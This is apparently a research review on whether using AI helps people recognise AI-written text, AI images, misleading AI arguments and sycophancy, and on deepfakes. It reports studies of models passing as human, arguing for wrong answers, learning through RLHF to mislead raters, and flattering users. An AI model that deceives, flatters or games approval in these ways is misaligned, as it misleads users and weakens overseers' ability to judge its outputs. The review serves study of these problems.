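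People may overestimate how much time AI saves them partly because working with it feels easier. In the second study by Yu and colleagues, people who used the chatbot reported less mental effort than those who worked alone (1.74 against 2.36 on a 7-point scale), but the time they saved was too small to distinguish from zero. Some of METR's programmers also said that working with AI took less effort, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explained the slowdown. No experiment has varied effort and speed separately.

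Fluent answers may also distort people's view of their own performance. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations misled people and raised their confidence in the AI, not in themselves. People who adopt a fluent answer as their own may carry that confidence over to their estimate of their own score, but this is an inference.

People might also take credit for the tool's work. Fisher and Oppenheimer showed in 2021 that people who get outside help, such as hints, can mistake the resulting success for their own competence. Ballotti tested this with AI and found the opposite, lower expectations. Participants in the first study by Fernandes and colleagues did not take credit either. They overestimated how many problems they could have solved without ChatGPT, but their estimate was 11.6 both before and after working on 20 problems with it.

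The last possible explanation is that people accept the first reply and never look for mistakes. In the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, 59 per cent of participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer. According to Aalto University, most people rarely sent more than one message per problem, and Welsch suggests that requiring several might give them better cues to how well they were doing. The study did not test this suggestion. People who treated ChatGPT as a partner, or used it only to check their own answers, were not noticeably more accurate about their scores than those who trusted it. More messages might not help much without feedback on which answers were right.

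## Do frequent AI users recognise AI-made text and images better?

People who use an LLM know that a machine wrote its replies, even if they often don't find out whether the answers are right. Each reply is therefore a labelled example of machine writing, and someone who works with LLMs all day reads thousands. If use alone improves any judgment about AI, it should improve the ability to recognise machine writing.

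Most people start out poor at recognising AI-made content. *Is This Book AI-Generated? (2026)* sums up earlier research in which 4,600 people distinguished AI-written self-descriptions from human ones with only 50 to 52 per cent accuracy. With poems, readers were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Some frequent AI users do far better with text, but there is little evidence that use helps people recognise AI-made images.

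### Five readers and 300 articles

For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to read 300 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic, and an LLM wrote a counterpart to each, of similar length, from the same title and subtitle. The readers saw the articles in random order without their titles. They judged whether a person or an AI had written each one, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their decision in a paragraph. They never learned which ones they had got wrong.

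The researchers began with five readers with widely varying experience of LLMs. Four either didn't use LLMs or used them only for tasks other than writing. On a first batch of 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o, these four identified 57 per cent of the AI articles but also flagged about 52 per cent of the human ones, so they did about as well as chance. Their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5. The fifth, a freelance editor who used LLMs every day and edited their output, classified almost all the articles correctly.

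Russell and colleagues then looked for more people like the editor and recruited ten who wrote or edited for a living, used LLMs often and had experience editing LLM text. Each took a short test of five articles that had fooled most of the original readers. The five people who got at least four right went on to the full batch of 60, and four of them reached the required 54 correct answers. Those four and the original editor judged the other 240 articles.

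Some of the AI-written articles came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and some from o1-pro, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. In two batches, the researchers also tried to disguise the AI's work. They had GPT-4o paraphrase its own articles sentence by sentence, and they gave o1-pro a guide to the clues readers used to spot AI writing and told it to evade detection.

Across all 300 articles, the majority vote of the five readers was wrong once. Only one of the automatic detectors that the researchers tested, a commercial program called Pangram, came close. The published rates for each reader give these counts:

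| | AI articles missed (of 150) | Human articles wrongly flagged (of 150) | Errors in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Reader 2 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Reader 3 | 61 | 3 | 64 |
| Reader 4 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Reader 5 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The readers were right 91 per cent of the time on average. If five readers were each that accurate and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be wrong about 0.7 per cent of the time, or twice in 300. The panel's single error is therefore roughly what we would expect from a vote among good readers, and someone deciding alone would do noticeably worse. If Reader 2 checked 100 student essays, ten of them written by an AI, the rates in the table imply that Reader 2 would catch about nine of the ten and wrongly accuse about eleven students.

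### How typical the five are

The readers' high scores on the first batch partly reflect selection, since only those who scored well stayed in. The 240 later articles are a fair test, and the readers' vote was wrong on only one of them, so these five people can recognise AI-written articles.

It is much less clear how many frequent users share this ability. Of the eleven who wrote with LLMs regularly, five qualified. Someone who could get 70 per cent of such hard articles right would still fail the short qualifying test nearly half the time, so some of those who didn't qualify may also have been good at spotting AI text, but nobody tested them further. Russell and colleagues say they were trying to find the upper limit of human performance, which is a narrower aim than their title suggests.

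Three of the four poor readers were writers, editors or tutors who had hardly used LLMs, and the fourth worked in finance and used LLMs every day. Most of the five good readers both worked with words and used LLMs daily. This hints that neither language work nor daily use is enough by itself, but the sample was only nine people, and they were not randomly assigned to their habits. Editors who take on LLM text may have been unusually alert to style before they ever saw a chatbot.

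One reader's results suggest that the readers learned from the AI systems they had used. Reader 2 knew only ChatGPT and looked mainly for words it often uses. In the batch with Claude's articles, this reader missed six of the 30 AI articles and wrongly flagged nine of the 30 human ones. But three other readers who had never used Claude each caught at least 29 of its 30 articles, so most of what they knew was not specific to one company's model.

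### What the good readers noticed

The good readers mentioned vocabulary in 53 per cent of their explanations. They knew words that LLMs overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". They mentioned sentence structure in 36 per cent, for instance the habit of listing exactly three things. They also mentioned flawless grammar, a lack of surprise or humour, and quotations in which every expert talks the same way.

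The readers who were poor at spotting AI text paid attention to some of the same features but drew the wrong conclusions. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI, attributed any neutral tone to AI, and thought people were more likely than AI to write grammatically, when the reverse is true. They were wrong about how LLMs write, which a person could learn by reading a lot of LLM text with some care.

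The good readers also seem to have known more than they could put into words. When Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o the guide to the readers' clues and asked it to detect AI articles, it caught one of the 30 disguised o1-pro articles. Four of the five readers caught between 26 and 30, even though the disguise was designed around their advice. GPT-4o may be a poor judge, but the list of clues doesn't capture the whole skill. No single reader noticed every clue. Only Reader 1 spotted that the AI's made-up people had predictable names, although an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63 per cent of GPT-4o's articles and 70 per cent of Claude's.

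Readers' confidence was a poor guide to their skill. On the first batch, the good readers were right about 95 per cent of the time and the poor ones about 52 per cent, but their average confidence was similar, at 4.39 and 4.03.

### Pictures of places

In a survey by Högemann and colleagues, 104 German-speaking adults judged whether 50 pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors were real or made by one of five AI image generators. They were right 63.7 per cent of the time. Those who had used AI image tools identified 32.4 pictures correctly on average, compared with 30.9 for those who had not. But once the researchers allowed for differences between pictures and between people, neither this experience nor general use of AI tools had a clear effect.

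In the same study, differences between participants accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in whether an answer was right, while differences between pictures accounted for 24 per cent. When people barely differ in ability, no fact about them can predict it well, including how much they use AI.

They did differ in confidence, and the Brier scores got worse with every kind of experience.

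| | Participants | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Never use AI tools | 14 | 0.207 |
| Use them occasionally | 46 | 0.262 |
| Use them regularly | 44 | 0.272 |
| No experience with AI image tools | 42 | 0.228 |
| Experience with AI image tools | 62 | 0.280 |
| Don't work with visual media | 89 | 0.253 |
| Work with visual media | 15 | 0.296 |

Someone who rated every picture at 50, expressing no view either way, would have scored 0.25, and the experienced groups did worse than that. The comparison by image-tool use is more reliable than the one with the 14 never-users, because both of its groups are reasonably large. Högemann and colleagues suggest that experience may make people overconfident, but the ambiguous confidence scale and the lack of random assignment weaken all these comparisons.

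### Pictures of faces

AI-made faces can be harder to recognise than AI-made places, at least once images with obvious flaws are removed. Researchers at UNSW Sydney and the Australian National University showed 200 faces, half of them AI-made, to 125 people. Dolan (2026) reports in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* that 89 motivated volunteers got 50.7 per cent right, while the other 36 participants, "super-recognisers" with an exceptional ability to recognise human faces, got 57.3 per cent right. Only the super-recognisers were more often right when they felt more confident.

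The researchers also simulated a vote. Pooling the answers of eight super-recognisers raised their accuracy considerably, for the same reason that it helped the readers of articles. It did not help the volunteers, because they were guessing.

AI faces tend to be unusually average, with regular proportions and few quirks, and the super-recognisers were more likely to call such faces fake. The volunteers missed this pattern and went by age instead, tending to assume that older-looking faces were real.

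Amy Dawel, one of the researchers, blames hands-on exposure for some of the misplaced confidence. In Gilbert (2026), *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, she says that people think they can tell "because they've played with popular AI tools like ChatGPT or DALL·E", whose pictures are less realistic than the best. This is plausible, but the experiment divided people by their skill with faces, not by their use of AI. The faces came from StyleGAN2, according to the security company Bitdefender, and that generator dates from 2019. The main problem may therefore be that ChatGPT's pictures look different from these faces, rather than less realistic, and that knowing the look of one generator helps little with another.

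Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025) built a test of how well people tell real faces from AI-generated ones (*Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*). They also measured how well people could distinguish and remember similar-looking objects of many kinds, familiar and unfamiliar. This general ability predicted success on the face test better than face recognition, intelligence or experience with AI did. Scores held steady when people retook the test.

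Stable scores show that people don't change much between one test and the next, but they don't show much about what a year of practice with feedback might do. Neuroscience News' *Why Some People Are Naturally Better at Detecting AI Images* therefore goes too far in concluding from them that the skill is "baked-in". "Experience with AI" is also a loose category, since someone who uses an LLM for spreadsheets every day may never have looked closely at an AI face. The Vanderbilt result is good evidence that ordinary experience with AI makes little difference to how well people recognise AI faces, and that some people start with an advantage unrelated to AI.

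### Confidence in the Yale poll

The Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026) reports on a March 2026 survey of 3,429 registered American voters. Young adults used AI the most. Of those aged 18 to 34, 19 per cent said they had never interacted with it, compared with 41 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

The poll also asked people how well they could recognise AI images, then tested them on four headshots, two from a stock photo library and two from Google's image generator Nano Banana 2.0. Dozier (2026), in *Gen Z’s Ability to Detect AI Is Far Lower Than You’d Expect*, writes that young adults were overwhelmingly confident, but that 80 per cent of them could identify AI images only half the time. If that means that 80 per cent spotted at most one of the two fakes, they did about as well as people tossing coins, 75 per cent of whom would also spot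 at most one. Latina Lista's newsletter *The Generation That’s About to Change Everything* (2026) likewise describes the young voters' performance as barely better than a coin flip.

A test with two fakes can't show whether any one person can spot them, though with 2,008 young voters it gives a fair picture of the group. A more serious limitation is that the poll compares age groups. Young adults use AI more than older adults, but they also differ in many other ways, so their confidence may have nothing to do with using AI. Confidence is also widespread among Americans of all ages. In Verasight's *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos*, a survey from November 2025, 71 per cent of 1,000 adults had at least some confidence that they could recognise an AI video.

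### Why the results differ

Text length probably explains a good deal of the difference in accuracy between long articles and short posts. Suppose, using invented rates, that a telltale phrase appears once in every 200 words of AI text and once in every 2,000 words of human text, and that half of the texts are AI-made. In a 50-word post, a reader who takes one such phrase as proof will catch 22 per cent of AI posts and wrongly flag 2 or 3 per cent of human ones, and so will be right about 60 per cent of the time. In a 700-word article, the reader can wait for two such phrases, and will then catch 86 per cent of AI articles, wrongly flag 5 per cent of human ones and be right about 91 per cent of the time. The same knowledge can therefore make a reader accurate on long articles but only slightly better than chance on short posts.

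Russell and colleagues used articles averaging about 700 words, and their readers read only eight to twelve an hour. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) instead gave 1,054 people about two fragments of news each, and they rated human and machine writing almost identically, even when the machine was a small model that anyone can download. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) reports that people spent an average of 7.3 seconds on each picture and were right 54 per cent of the time. Those who repeated the 20-picture test improved only a little.

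How participants were selected matters about as much. Russell and colleagues report results for the best frequent users they could find, while most of the other studies report averages. Unselected users do much less well. In a Czech experiment with text, how often people used AI did not predict their accuracy. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found that, before training, frequent users judged 72 per cent of images correctly and rare users 68 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. Some people in the face studies also did exceptionally well. James Dunn, who led the Australian study, told Dolan that some of the people who were best at spotting AI faces weren't super-recognisers. A panel of those people might do as well as the five readers, but that wouldn't show that looking at faces makes people experts.

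People also use text and image tools differently. Someone who edits LLM drafts for a living knows they are AI-written, goes over each sentence, changes what sounds wrong and compares it with what a person would have written. Most people who make a picture with an AI tool look it over, then keep it or try again. They see other people's AI pictures mainly online, where nobody labels them. They notice the clumsy fakes and take the good ones for photographs, so they recognise only the easy cases. Dozier suspects that low-quality, outlandish AI videos on social media similarly leave young people thinking that AI videos are still easy to identify.

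Finally, some of the image studies deliberately used hard cases. The Australian researchers screened out faces with visible flaws, and Pavão selected fakes that were difficult to spot, whereas the AI articles were mostly whatever the model wrote in response to a standard prompt. Other collections of pictures are much easier. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits (2026)* uses data from 1,667 people who recognised about 85 per cent of portraits correctly. They were right about 80 per cent of the pictures by ChatGPT-4o and 89 per cent of those by Google's Imagen 3. More confident people also scored higher (correlation 0.38). So some people can recognise AI pictures, but their accuracy depends heavily on which generator made the pictures and who picked the examples.

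None of these studies varied one of these conditions while keeping the rest the same, so we can't tell how much each contributes. At most, the evidence supports the claim that close work with LLM text can make some people very good at recognising it in long articles.

### Cues that go out of date

Early AI faces had distorted teeth, or glasses that merged into the skin, so learning to look for these flaws made sense at the time. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits (2026)* describes detection as "a moving target" because both the generators and the people looking at their pictures change.

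In the survey by Högemann and colleagues, participants recognised 87 per cent of the images from one generator, Kolors, but only 29 per cent of those from another, FLUX.1-dev. Their average confidence on the FLUX.1-dev images was still 65 out of 100, only slightly lower than for the others. The AUC of their confidence for these images was 0.42, where 0.5 is chance, so they tended to be more confident when they were wrong. They were presumably looking for the usual mistakes in shadows and reflections, and became confident when they found none. With five images per generator, one or two unusually convincing pictures could account for some of this.

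The signs of AI writing also change. The AI articles that Russell and colleagues collected tended to avoid dashes, and the study's readers took dashes as a sign of a human author, whereas many people now take a long dash as a sign of ChatGPT. When o1-pro came out during the study, it used the names of real people, so names like Emily and Sarah were no longer a clue. It also used slang and contractions, which Reader 3, a copy editor who used ChatGPT every day, had taken as signs of a human author. Reader 3 identified five of o1-pro's 30 articles as AI-written, and then none of the 30 disguised ones.

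*A Penny for Your Prompts (2026)*, a study of people who answer surveys with the help of an LLM, cites research suggesting that people are starting to write more like LLMs. That would make vocabulary a less useful clue even if the models never change. When the good readers mistook human writing for AI writing, 31 per cent of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the human author had written "delve" or "crucial". Two raters in the survey study did recognise LLM answers fairly well, and 80 per cent of the participants they suspected also failed the researchers' automatic checks. The researchers think the raters succeeded because few people were trying to hide their use of an LLM, and expect this kind of detection to work "if only for the moment".

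Regular users of current models at least have a chance to notice such changes, because they see new examples with each new model. The good readers had never used a model like o1-pro, but they sensed that its articles were harder to judge. Their average confidence fell from about 4.4 to 4.2, and they gave the disguised articles the lowest possible rating 15 per cent of the time.

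## Does experience help people notice when an AI misleads them?

An AI can mislead people about what it is, what is true, and what its instructions or training steer it towards. Experience might well help with the first, since regular users know how chatbots usually write, and some of them recognise AI-written articles very reliably. Experience gives them fewer clues in the other two cases. A false claim reads like a true one until somebody checks it, and advice that an AI slants to please its reader may contain no false claims.

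### Passing for human

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of whether a machine can pass as human. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then has to say which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 adults recruited online. Participants played eight rounds of up to five minutes, four as the interrogator and four as the hidden human.

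Some of the LLMs received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received instructions to play a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, writes very short messages without full stops and doesn't pretend to know much. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

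| | Students | Online recruits | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with the character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was playing a character, interrogators picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Guessing would have given about 50 per cent, so they did sense a difference between it and the real person, but they mistook which was which.

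Participants were misled by their idea of how a machine talks. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Ordinary use of a chatbot teaches people its default manner, which is polite and well informed. LLMs that weren't given a character scored low, which suggests that many people can recognise that manner, but a paragraph of instructions is enough to change it.

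In an exit survey, participants reported how much they knew about LLMs and how often they used chatbots. Neither answer predicted accuracy in either group, and Jones and Bergen point out that this includes people who do research on LLMs or talk to chatbots every day. But each interrogator gave only four verdicts, so individual scores are very noisy, and the study could have missed a modest advantage for experienced users.

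Practice within the experiment did not clearly improve accuracy either. Under the rules, interrogators would learn who was who after each game, so they had feedback, though on only four cases. Among the online recruits, but not the students, accuracy was related to the number of games completed, and a single link of this kind can easily arise by chance when researchers test many variables.

Interrogators' accuracy depended more on their tactics than on their knowledge. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games. They were most accurate when they said something strange to see how the other side reacted, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make an LLM ignore its instructions. Few interrogators did either. Jones and Bergen suggest testing whether people can learn these techniques.

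*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticises short tests of this kind, including an earlier one by Jones and Bergen, because they show only that an AI can be good at a simple game that people play badly. That is a fair objection to treating the result as proof of intelligence, but it does not weaken the finding that people play the game badly. Five minutes of text is also about as much as many people see of a stranger online.

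### Arguing for wrong answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether exposure protects people from being persuaded of false claims. Participants were paid to answer ten two-choice questions correctly, which included trivia, illusions and forecasts. Of the 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone. The others chatted about each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant paid to be convincing. For each question, the computer randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

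| | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone got 70.2 per cent right. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised accuracy more than the human persuaders did when it argued for the truth, and lowered it more when it didn't. However, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier comparisons and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and humans, though results varied with the model, the subject and the form of the conversation.

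Claude's influence shrank as the quiz went on. When it argued for a wrong answer, the share of people who chose that answer averaged 45.7 per cent and fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question. If the decline was steady, the share went from about 53 per cent on the first question to about 39 per cent on the tenth. People working alone chose the wrong answer about 30 per cent of the time, so the increase in wrong answers caused by Claude would have shrunk by more than half. The human persuaders lost no influence during the quiz. In a second study, another LLM, DeepSeek v3, lost influence at nearly the same rate as Claude.

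Quiz takers seem to have become better at telling Claude's good advice from its bad advice, instead of growing suspicious of everything. They might also have tired of Claude, since its messages used more repetitive rhetoric than the human ones and readers may resist a sales pitch once they recognise it. But Claude had moved people by similar amounts toward right and wrong answers, so boredom should have weakened its good and bad advice about equally. When Claude argued for the right answer, its influence fell by only about 0.45 points per question, which could be chance.

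Liu and colleagues found a likely source of the learning. After quiz takers stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, the share of Claude's suggestions they followed dropped from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference. The researchers did not plan these analyses in advance, but they found the same pattern with DeepSeek.

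This seems to conflict with the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which students who never saw the correct answers relied on a bad advisor as much as on a good one. The difficulty of the questions may explain the difference. Those students would have got about half their puzzles right on their own, compared with 70 per cent for the quiz takers. The quiz takers could therefore catch the AI more often without help. If so, exposure teaches people about an AI's false claims mainly in subjects they already know. A ten-question quiz also doesn't show whether the wariness lasted until the next day or carried over to another chatbot.

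An AI is more persuasive when it gives reasons than when it only gives a verdict. Danry and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, distinguish three kinds of AI misinformation about the news: an invented headline, a wrong label on a headline, and an argument for the wrong label. They found that deceptive explanations convinced people more than honest ones did. A deceptive explanation can include whatever makes the story coherent because it doesn't have to fit the facts.

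In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an LLM that argued either for or against it. Both kinds of conversation changed people's beliefs, and Costello and colleagues conclude that people are not inherently better at resisting an AI that misleads than one that informs. A correction afterwards reversed the damage, consistent with evidence that people learn more from being told the truth than from the conversation itself. Instructing the model to give only accurate information, which requires nothing of the user, made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

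### How training on approval hides mistakes

An LLM can also become misleading without anyone instructing it to mislead. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the model to earn higher predicted ratings. This works well as long as raters can tell good answers from bad ones.

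Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, and that raters approve of 90 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 54 + 12 = 66 per cent. The model could raise this to 78 per cent by getting 80 questions right (72 + 6 = 78). It could also reach 78 per cent by still getting 60 right but arguing so well for its 40 wrong answers that raters approve of 60 per cent of them (54 + 24 = 78). Training on rater approval rewards both equally, and the second may be easier.

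Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training a model on human feedback can teach it to mislead people. To check that the reward was responsible, they also trained a model that was rewarded only for correct answers to questions about texts or for programs that passed every test. Its answers became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell, so the answers people approved of were often not the most accurate ones. On the question-answering task, people often marked themselves unsure because the explanations weren't convincing.

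Training an AI on human ratings can make users' experience less useful. If raters catch clumsy mistakes and miss polished ones, training will tend to remove the mistakes that experienced users have learned to spot.

Approval can also reward flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too agreeable. According to *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI blamed a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The public noticed that episode, but milder flattery is still normal. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for what the user was already inclined to do than against it. This slant has not changed noticeably in size since 2024.

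### Flattery that passes for objectivity

Researchers call AI models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026) quotes a model's reply to someone who had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed. The model attributed the pretence to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

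Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Half got a version that treated their behaviour as justified, and half got one that treated it as unjustified. People who talked to the flattering version were more convinced they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In their written comments, they called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as the other group used those words for theirs.

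The 2025 experiments don't quite support Schneier on Security's conclusion that people couldn't tell sycophantic replies from objective ones, because each participant saw only one of the two versions. The supposedly objective version was also hardly objective, since the researchers had instructed it to find fault.

However, other studies show the same pattern. Rathje and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that people regarded sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Expectations may be partly responsible. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, report that people expect more objective answers from an AI than from another person asked the same question. Someone who complains to a friend about a sister knows that the friend is on their side, but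 may not allow for the same bias in a chatbot.

Making a chatbot more accurate can reduce users' trust in it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with it. In separate tests, they repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions. The version told to put accuracy first ended up right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the ordinary version and 9 per cent for a version told to agree with the user. But participants trusted the accurate version less than the ordinary one (3.7 out of 5 against 4.3) and found it less respectful and less satisfying than any other version. They did not rate the most agreeable version significantly differently from the ordinary one on any of these measures.

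Participants had little chance to notice the difference in accuracy because they were discussing opinions. The accurate version may also have sounded colder, and Naveed and Fain could not separate the effect of its tone from the effect of its disagreement.

Flattery is especially hard to notice when it works by selecting true information. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths had people work with a chatbot to find a hidden rule about numbers, which was that they were even. An ordinary chatbot misled people as much as one instructed to give examples confirming the user's guess. Of the people who saw random even numbers instead, 29.5 per cent found the rule, nearly five times the share among users of the ordinary chatbot. Someone who guesses "multiples of four" and sees only 8, 12 and 20 has been shown nothing false, so checking each example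 would not reveal the problem.

### Whether regular users see through flattery

Bo and colleagues had the same people try a flattering and a corrective chatbot, which makes their study a fairer test of whether people notice the difference. Twenty-four students new to machine learning spent about 15 minutes repairing faulty programs with each chatbot. On average, they achieved 49 per cent of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5 per cent with the flattering one, but they rated the two equally helpful and reliable. When asked whether the chatbots differed, only seven students described anything like excessive agreement. Neither the students' use of LLMs nor their knowledge of machine learning predicted who noticed.

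Most students who already knew that chatbots can flatter users did not notice it in the experiment. Twelve students told the interviewers about over-agreeable chatbots they had used in daily life. Four of them spotted the flattery, compared with three of the other twelve. One student said that a chatbot's agreement "makes me take things with a grain of salt", but noticed no difference between the two chatbots and blamed the poorer result with the flattering one on having asked bad questions.

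Flattery did seem to harm heavy users less. Bo and colleagues scored how confidently the students believed true statements about the task, and their estimates imply that flattery lowered light users' scores by about 22 points and heavy users' by about 4. This is weak evidence, because it comes from 24 people and the number of correct beliefs they held didn't show the same pattern. But heavy users may have learned to give less weight to a chatbot's agreement in general, without noticing when a particular response was flattering them.

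Larger studies have produced conflicting results on this. Cheng and colleagues found that people who used AI more, or knew of more AI models, were as easily swayed as others, and inferred that anyone can be susceptible. But it takes far more participants to detect a difference in an effect between groups than to detect the effect itself, so their experiments may have missed a moderate advantage for frequent users.

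Conlon and Schwardmann found such an advantage. Each of their 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of thirty that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and forecasting the stock market. They first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or decided alone. The ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, its advice brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had predicted the opposite.

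An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the AI's information supports investing $50, while a cautious user is inclined to invest $30 and a bold one $70. The AI shifts its advice $10 towards each user's inclination, so they hear $40 and $60. If they take the advice at face value, the gap between them shrinks from $40 to $20. If they know that the AI shifts its advice by about $10 and correct for it, both invest $50. But if the AI shifts its advice by $30 and they still correct for only $10, they end up at $30 and $70, where they began. In the experiment, people who used a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic likewise ended up about as far apart as those who had decided alone.

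The advice brought people together more if they used AI at least weekly. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that less frequent users are more naive about flattery. Another possible explanation is that frequent users follow AI advice more readily, which would also bring them together because the advice was useful on balance. The effect of the advice showed no trend over the ten decisions, so whatever regular users had learned, they learned before the experiment.

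### Mistake or motive

Nobody has randomly assigned people to use AI for weeks or months and then measured how well they detect one that is misleading them. The evidence comes from single sessions and from comparisons between people who already had different habits. There is no direct evidence on whether use helps people recognise a hidden aim. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues could see that an advisor was often wrong, but could not tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them. A proper test would need honest AIs that make mistakes as well as deceptive ones, to allow for response bias.

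In principle, people can infer a motive from the pattern of an AI's errors. Honest mistakes fall in all directions, while a shopping assistant that favours its owner's brand always errs towards that brand. Flattery is harder to detect this way because its direction depends on the user. A flattering chatbot leans towards each user's own opinions, so each may conclude that it has good judgment.

Asking a chatbot about the same matter from both sides would reveal its sycophancy. Naveed and Fain gave their chatbots 1,591 pairs of stories, each pair told by the two parties to a quarrel. The ordinary chatbot told both parties that they were not to blame in 25 per cent of the pairs, and the most sycophantic version did so in 63 per cent. People who ask for advice about a quarrel normally tell only their own side, so they seldom see this kind of evidence in everyday use.

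## Does contact with AI fakes make people doubt what is real?

People who know how good AI fakes have become can dismiss something genuine. Most research on this mistake concerns deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made or AI-altered recordings and images of people saying or doing things they never said or did. In experiments, warnings about deepfakes have mostly made people more suspicious of fake and real clips alike, without making them better at telling the two apart. The effects on trust in news have been small, and readers of one newspaper visited it slightly more after a quiz in which most of them failed to spot AI pictures. But nearly all the participants watched clips, read statements or took a quiz instead of using AI tools, so the results are only indirect evidence about hands-on exposure.

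### The liar's dividend

In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) described two ways that deepfakes help liars. A liar can make a fake that contradicts a true accusation, though an expert may expose it. Or the liar can claim that a genuine recording is a deepfake. Chesney and Citron call the benefit of this second tactic the liar's dividend. The tactic requires no technology, only an audience that has heard of deepfakes, so they expect the dividend to grow "in proportion to success in educating the public" about them.

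Politicians used the tactic before deepfakes were common. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) gives the example of Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister, who responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia in 2017 by saying he had seen "fake photos that date back to 2012". He did not say which pictures he meant, so people could no longer be sure which were real.

The liar's dividend is what a particular person gains when others doubt a specific piece of genuine evidence. It differs from general distrust of the media, which is a low opinion of newspapers and broadcasters that may lead people to doubt whatever they report. Someone could trust their newspaper completely and still believe a politician who says that a genuine clip on social media is a deepfake. Chesney and Citron expect widespread distrust of news to make such claims easier to believe, but a study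 that measures only distrust does not measure the dividend.

The dividend works as they describe only if knowing about fakes makes people more willing to doubt genuine evidence, and if people think better of a politician who calls genuine evidence fake. Researchers have tested these two steps separately.

### How doubt can pass for skill

Suppose a group of people judges 100 fake clips and 100 real ones, then reads a warning about deepfakes and judges 200 similar clips.

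| | Fakes called fake | Real clips called fake | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| After the warning | 75 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 130 of 200 (65%) |

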